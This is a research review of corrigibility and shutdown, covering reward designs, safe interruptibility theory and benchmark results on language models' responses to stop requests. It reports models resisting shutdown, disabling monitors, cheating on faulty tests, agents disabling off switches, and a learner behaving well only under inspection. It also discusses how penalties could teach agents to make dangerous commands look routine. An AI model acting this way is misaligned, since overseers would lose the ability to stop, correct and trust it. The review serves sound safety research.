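*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to turn almost any goal into one that gives the agent no reason to resist correction. In its example, a robot has to reach a target in a grid. On the way it crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and it can take a detour to press a button that disables such requests.

The method has three steps. The agent first gets the ability to refuse a shutdown request at no cost, so it no longer has a reason to take the detour. Its reward for an action is then the value it would expect under the original goal if it refused all requests, whether or not it actually refuses. Finally, it gets a small bonus for accepting. With invented values and a bonus of 0.1, the options look like this:

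| Plan | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the robot refuses, and if its developers forbid refusal, it presses the button. After the transformation, it goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown. The agent receives its reward when it chooses the action and gives no weight to later rewards, so it has no reason to protect its goal. This holds however likely the human is to be right, unlike in the off-switch game.

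Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by prompting them with the transformed goal. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting faulty tests, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to do so. They disabled the monitor 73.4% of the time when told only to pass the tests, and 1.0% of the time when given the transformed goal. With the transformed goal, they still cheated in 92% of cases, which fits the theory, since the method makes an agent accept correction but doesn't improve its goal. The test shows that models can follow such a goal when prompted, but Hudson leaves open whether training would instil it more robustly.

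Ordinary intervention records don't include the value this method needs most, the value of an action if the agent had refused the user's stop request. If a developer scored sessions that ended in a stop as failures, the model could learn to avoid being stopped. Hudson's training procedure estimates the missing value by having the agent comply with only some of the requests it has chosen to accept, with a probability that falls during training. Ignoring accepted requests is reasonable in a simulation but not with real users. Sessions without a stop request are more useful, because accepting and refusing lead to the same result when nobody makes a request.

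### Corrigibility as the only goal

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose removing the competing goal. The model's only aim would be to help a designated person, the principal, understand, direct and correct it. It would do other tasks because the principal asked for them. It would have no task of its own to protect from interruption, so developers would not need to balance obedience against anything else.

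In one of the proposal's examples, a principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this as a failure because the agent pursued something other than the principal's control. They also count it as a failure if the agent refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. The design therefore depends heavily on who the principal is. Potham and Harms suggest certifying principals and adding technical limits on some harmful actions, but those limits would have to come from outside the agent's single goal.

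Intervention data would be more useful here than in the other designs. Potham and Harms propose fine-tuning models on collected and synthetic examples of principals interacting with corrigible models, and these could include real corrections. A case where the user was wrong and the agent complied anyway would be a good training example, although it would count against deferring under the learning-to-defer rule. Ordinary logs would need careful selection, because they don't always show whether the user had the authority to give an order, and an agent that halts only because the software forces it to isn't demonstrating a wish to be corrected.

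Potham and Harms expect corrigibility to reinforce itself, much as Christiano does, and want to test whether it survives in larger models. Their paper proposes research but reports no results. In an October 2025 interview with Wiblin, Harms said that essentially no empirical work on the idea had followed.

### The Oversight Game

Of these designs, the one in *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) comes closest to learning deference from experience. At each step, an AI chooses between acting alone ("play") and asking, while a human chooses between trusting and overseeing. The human can change the action only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Both receive the same reward, which falls sharply for an unsafe action and slightly for asking or overseeing.

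Under certain conditions, if the AI benefits from acting alone where it used to ask, the human provably can't be worse off. When the human and the AI share one reward, this follows almost by definition, so the protection depends on whether the reward correctly describes what is unsafe.

In the main experiment, two 30-billion-parameter language models learned to play the roles of AI and "human" in scenarios such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. It was impressively selective, but the "human" was also a language model, and the environment guaranteed that an action was safe when the AI asked and the "human" oversaw.

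The human in this game doesn't have to be better at the task. In a grid-world version, the overseer knew nothing about the goal and picked a random action that avoided immediate danger. But the AI still asks only because asking raises its expected score. The penalty was 50 points for an unsafe action and 0.2 for asking and overseeing combined. For a single step, asking is therefore worthwhile when the risk of an unsafe action is above 0.2 / 50, or 0.4%. If the overseer caught only 14% of unsafe actions, the threshold would rise to 2.9%, and below it the AI would act alone.

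Intervention records could make the simulated human more realistic by showing when real reviewers pay attention and what they miss. The AI would then learn when a particular reviewer is worth asking, as competence-based deference requires. It would not learn to accept an unwelcome stop, because the game gives the human no way to intervene when the AI chooses to act alone.

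## Whether training under interruption teaches acceptance or avoidance

The corrigibility designs described so far start from a chosen goal. But an agent that people interrupt during training also learns from the interruptions, whether or not its developers intended that. It may learn to accept interruptions, carry on as if they never happened, or avoid them, for instance by disabling its off switch.

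### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for carrying to 0.5, leaving aside the time spent going out. The robot learns that carrying is less rewarding than sorting and stays indoors, even though the person intervened because of the rain and not to discourage carrying.

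An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do. However often people have stopped it, it settles on the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever stopped it again. It therefore has no reason to prevent interruptions or to seek them. In the formal version, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. In situation s, the agent takes action a with probability

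θ · I(s) · π′(a | s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s)

Here π is the agent's own policy, π′ is the policy during an interruption (such as standing still), and I(s) is the chance that the situation calls for an interruption. θ starts below 1 and rises towards 1 during training, because an agent that always had to stop in the same place would never explore beyond it.

Safe interruptibility differs from obedience because the designers build the override into the agent, which only has to avoid learning from it. That conflicts with the purpose of training on intervention records, which is to learn from what people stop. If rain would ruin the robot's motors, staying indoors would be the right lesson, but a safely interruptible robot would not learn it from being interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong avoid the conflict by assuming that the reward already describes the task correctly.

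Whether an agent has the property depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both estimate Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: reward + γ · (value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: reward + γ · (value of the next action that actually happens)

Suppose that carrying on outside is worth 10, a shutdown is worth 0, a person shuts the robot down half the time, and the discount factor γ is close to 1. Q-learning values going outside at about 10, while Sarsa averages the two outcomes and gets about 5. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. A small change fixes this by having Sarsa use the action the agent would have chosen instead of the one the interruption imposed.

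### When the executed action is not the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis to other kinds of override. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, which consists of situations, actions, the probabilities of what follows each action, rewards and the discount γ. In that model, whatever the agent chooses happens. A modified-action Markov decision process adds one component:

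P(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a happens in situation s when the agent's policy is π. Without overrides, it equals π(a | s). It can depend on the whole policy, so it can also represent a supervisor who first checks how the agent behaves in other situations.

A gridworld from Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, shows the effect. An agent has to cross a warehouse, where it loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal. The direct route passes through a corridor where, half the time, an override holds the agent in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button on a longer route disables the override. Suppose the direct route takes 7 steps and the route past the button takes 13:

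1. The direct route without an interruption earns 50 − 7 = 43.
2. The direct route with an interruption earns −100.
3. The direct route therefore earns −28.5 on average.
4. The route past the button earns 50 − 13 = 37.

An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives presses the button, because that route gives 37, while the direct route gives an average of −28.5 when interruptions are counted. An agent that learns as if nobody will interrupt it takes the direct route, because it values that route at 43.

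Q-learning takes the direct route because its training data record the action that the override imposed. The loss therefore lowers the estimate for that action, and the estimate for walking on stays high. If the data recorded the action the agent had chosen, the loss would lower the estimate for walking on, and Q-learning would learn to press the button too. Logs from coding agents store the agent's proposed command next to the user's refusal. A learner that attributed everything after the refusal to the proposed command would therefore lack the protection that Q-learning gets from recording the imposed action.

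Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on a slightly altered version of this gridworld. They also used another gridworld, in which the agent can drink whisky on its way to the goal. Drinking gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random. The evolution strategy in the table tries many policies and moves towards those that get the most reward.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
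|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the action the agent would have chosen | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the action that happened | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm did well in both settings. The algorithms that ignore overrides leave the switch alone, but they also ignore damage to their own ability to act.

### Behaving well only under inspection

Another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments concerns an agent that can do a task in simulation or in reality, and can do it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 or 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent cheats, the supervisor aborts the real task, which costs 3 points. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the setting it didn't choose. The average rewards below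 follow from these rules:

| Algorithm | Setting it chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, and Sarsa with the chosen action | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Sarsa with the action that happened | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Cheats | 2.7 |
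| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Works honestly | Works honestly | 1.8 |

Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. The evolution strategy earned the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor looked. It learned this without being programmed to deceive, because policies that passed the inspection and then cheated scored best. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable, although it earned the least, because the supervisor can see from its failures that the reward has a flaw.

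### How far the results reach language models

The proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions, a separate estimate for each situation-action pair, and unlimited visits to every pair. They describe only the end result of learning. A language model faces a practically unlimited range of situations, and training adjusts the same network for all of them, so the guarantees don't apply directly.

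The algorithms differ as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GRPO as the dominant baseline for training language-model agents with reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model attempt a task several times, then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. It is a policy-gradient method, a type that Leike and colleagues list as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification can sometimes help. Langlois and Everitt tried a basic policy-gradient method on one small problem, where it behaved differently from the other algorithms. They left a precise account to future work.

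Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task, and a reviewer halts the three that propose a risky deletion. If halted attempts receive no reward, training makes risky deletions rarer. It also reinforces anything else that kept the reviewer from stepping in, such as a vaguer description of a command.

This theory does not cover supervised fine-tuning because it trains a model to imitate examples. A model trained on sessions in which agents stopped when asked will probably tend to stop too, but ordinary logs contain few such sessions because the software usually stops the agent.

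A typed request to stop is part of the situation the model responds to, so even a Q-learning agent would learn whichever response brought the most reward. By contrast, a program that blocks a model's command is an override in Langlois and Everitt's sense. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that executes it, and that an instruction, however firm, is one more consideration for the model to weigh.

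### Corrections, penalties and ended episodes

Suppose a user stops an agent that is about to delete remote branches and types a command that deletes only local ones. In training, the developer can have the model copy the user's command, count the interruption as a penalty, or end the episode there, and each choice creates a different incentive.

If the model copies the user's command, its training score depends only on how closely it matches that command, so it gains nothing by preventing the stop or hiding its actions. But it copies bad corrections as readily as good ones, and this correction teaches it about branches, not about how to respond to a stop. Fine-tuning can also have effects that nobody expects from the examples. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) generated ordinary-looking training data that made models more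 inclined to resist shutdown in their answers.

If stops are penalized, the model's score depends on whether the reviewer steps in. Suppose a risky deletion saves work worth 2 points if it runs, and a stop loses 10 points and saves nothing. If p is the chance of a stop, proposing the deletion scores 2(1 − p) − 10p on average, which is positive when p is below about 17%. Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands only 13.6% of the time, so with reviewers like them the model would learn to propose the deletion. With more attentive reviewers, it could avoid the penalty by proposing safer commands or by making dangerous ones look routine, and the penalty doesn't distinguish between the two. Another gridworld by Leike and colleagues isolates this problem. The agent can see whether a supervisor is present, and taking a shortcut is penalized only when the supervisor is there. The agent scores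 highest by taking the shortcut whenever the supervisor is absent.

Ending the episode removes whatever reward the agent would have earned afterwards. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid the stop if it expects to gain 5 more points, and to provoke it if it expects to lose 5. It is indifferent only if it expects exactly zero. Both penalties and lost rewards can therefore teach an agent to look safe, as the Atari agent did when it found a corner where the blocker failed to detect danger.

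Leaving interrupted sessions out of the training data doesn't solve this, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce a bias of its own. An agent trained this way could learn to provoke a stop when a task was going badly, much as Cursor's Composer agent learned to issue invalid commands so that its failures wouldn't count.

### Shutdown during unfinished tasks

Researchers have tested how already trained language models respond to shutdown, but without varying how the models were trained. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message announced that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

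When the user's prompt told models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with a stricter measure that counted anything but immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied in 7% of runs with no advance instruction about shutdown, in 84% when the prompt told it to allow shutdown, and in all 1,000 runs when the prompt also made clear that shutdown came first. It still complied every time when the researchers said it would be wiped and replaced. Under the original instructions, it complied every time if the request came after it had finished the task.

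These results suggest that the models' resistance served to complete the task rather than to preserve themselves. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that this is exactly the concern, because staying on helps with almost any task. In the commenter's view, an explicit instruction may outweigh that reasoning without removing it. Thorstad is more sceptical about the wider implications because the task involved no serious harm, there was only one set-up, and the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came largely from one model.

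### Stop requests in the middle of coding work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models in more varied settings. It used 50 tasks each from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 of the real developer sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. Six kinds of shutdown request, such as a direct order, a cancelled task or a production failure, were each inserted at ten points in every recording, which made 63,000 tests across the seven models.

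The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to verify that the request came from the authorised operator. Continuing to work counted as non-compliance. In separate tests on the benchmarks, the request arrived as plain text with no way to check it. The researchers also hid false shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read. The right response to these was to keep working.

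| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | Developer sessions | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Stopped by a false request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
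| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The first four columns of figures give the share of genuine stop requests that each model did not follow. With a signature check, most models nearly always stopped. Without a check, a model that stops for anybody looks very compliant. Gemini also stopped for most of the false requests. A corrigible agent must stop for authorised people and nobody else, so both columns on the right matter. A model trained on logs in which every stop request was genuine would have no examples of requests it should ignore.

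Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the non-compliance, since 61% of non-compliant responses in the developer sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was authentic. In about a quarter of the non-compliant responses in those sessions, the model said it was putting the task first, though its stated reason may not be the real cause. In all three settings, models complied most often when the request said that the task had been cancelled, which fits the idea that unfinished work contributes to non-compliance. When there was no signature check, the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay in 77% of non-compliant responses.

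Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Two other language models, acting as judges, easily recognised the benchmark tasks as tests but found the developer sessions about as realistic as genuine transcripts. But the tests recorded only responses to requests that had already arrived, so an agent that discouraged its operator from ever sending one would count as fully compliant.

### Training on interventions and then testing shutdown

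No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on intervention records and then tested how it responds to shutdown. The nearest equivalent is *Parenting* (Frye and Feige, 2019), a gridworld study in which an agent asked a simulated overseer for guidance in unfamiliar places and showed the overseer pairs of short clips of its behaviour. The agent then learned to predict which actions the overseer preferred, which is close to copying corrections.

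After 50 such questions in the off-switch gridworld, the trained agent never chose to press the button in 100 trials. Frye and Feige also trained agents in a gridworld where the supervisor was sometimes absent, using only feedback collected while the supervisor was present. When the supervisor was absent, the agents never took the forbidden shortcut in 100 trials, although four got stuck against a wall.

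This supports the idea that copying creates less incentive to avoid oversight than rewards do. But the overseer was a program that gave perfect feedback and would never favour a clip in which the agent avoided interruption, so the agent learned about the button directly. The study doesn't show that corrections to ordinary work, such as a user's edits to a delete command, would teach an agent to leave its off switch alone.

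Researchers could test this with language models using existing data. The sessions from Baumann and colleagues contain real interruptions, and Biyani and colleagues have a method for turning such sessions into shutdown tests. Researchers could train three copies of a model on the interruptions, treating them as corrections for one copy, penalties for another and ended episodes for the third. Testing all three on new sessions, with and without an opportunity to prevent the stop request, would show whether the training signal changes how a model responds to being stopped.
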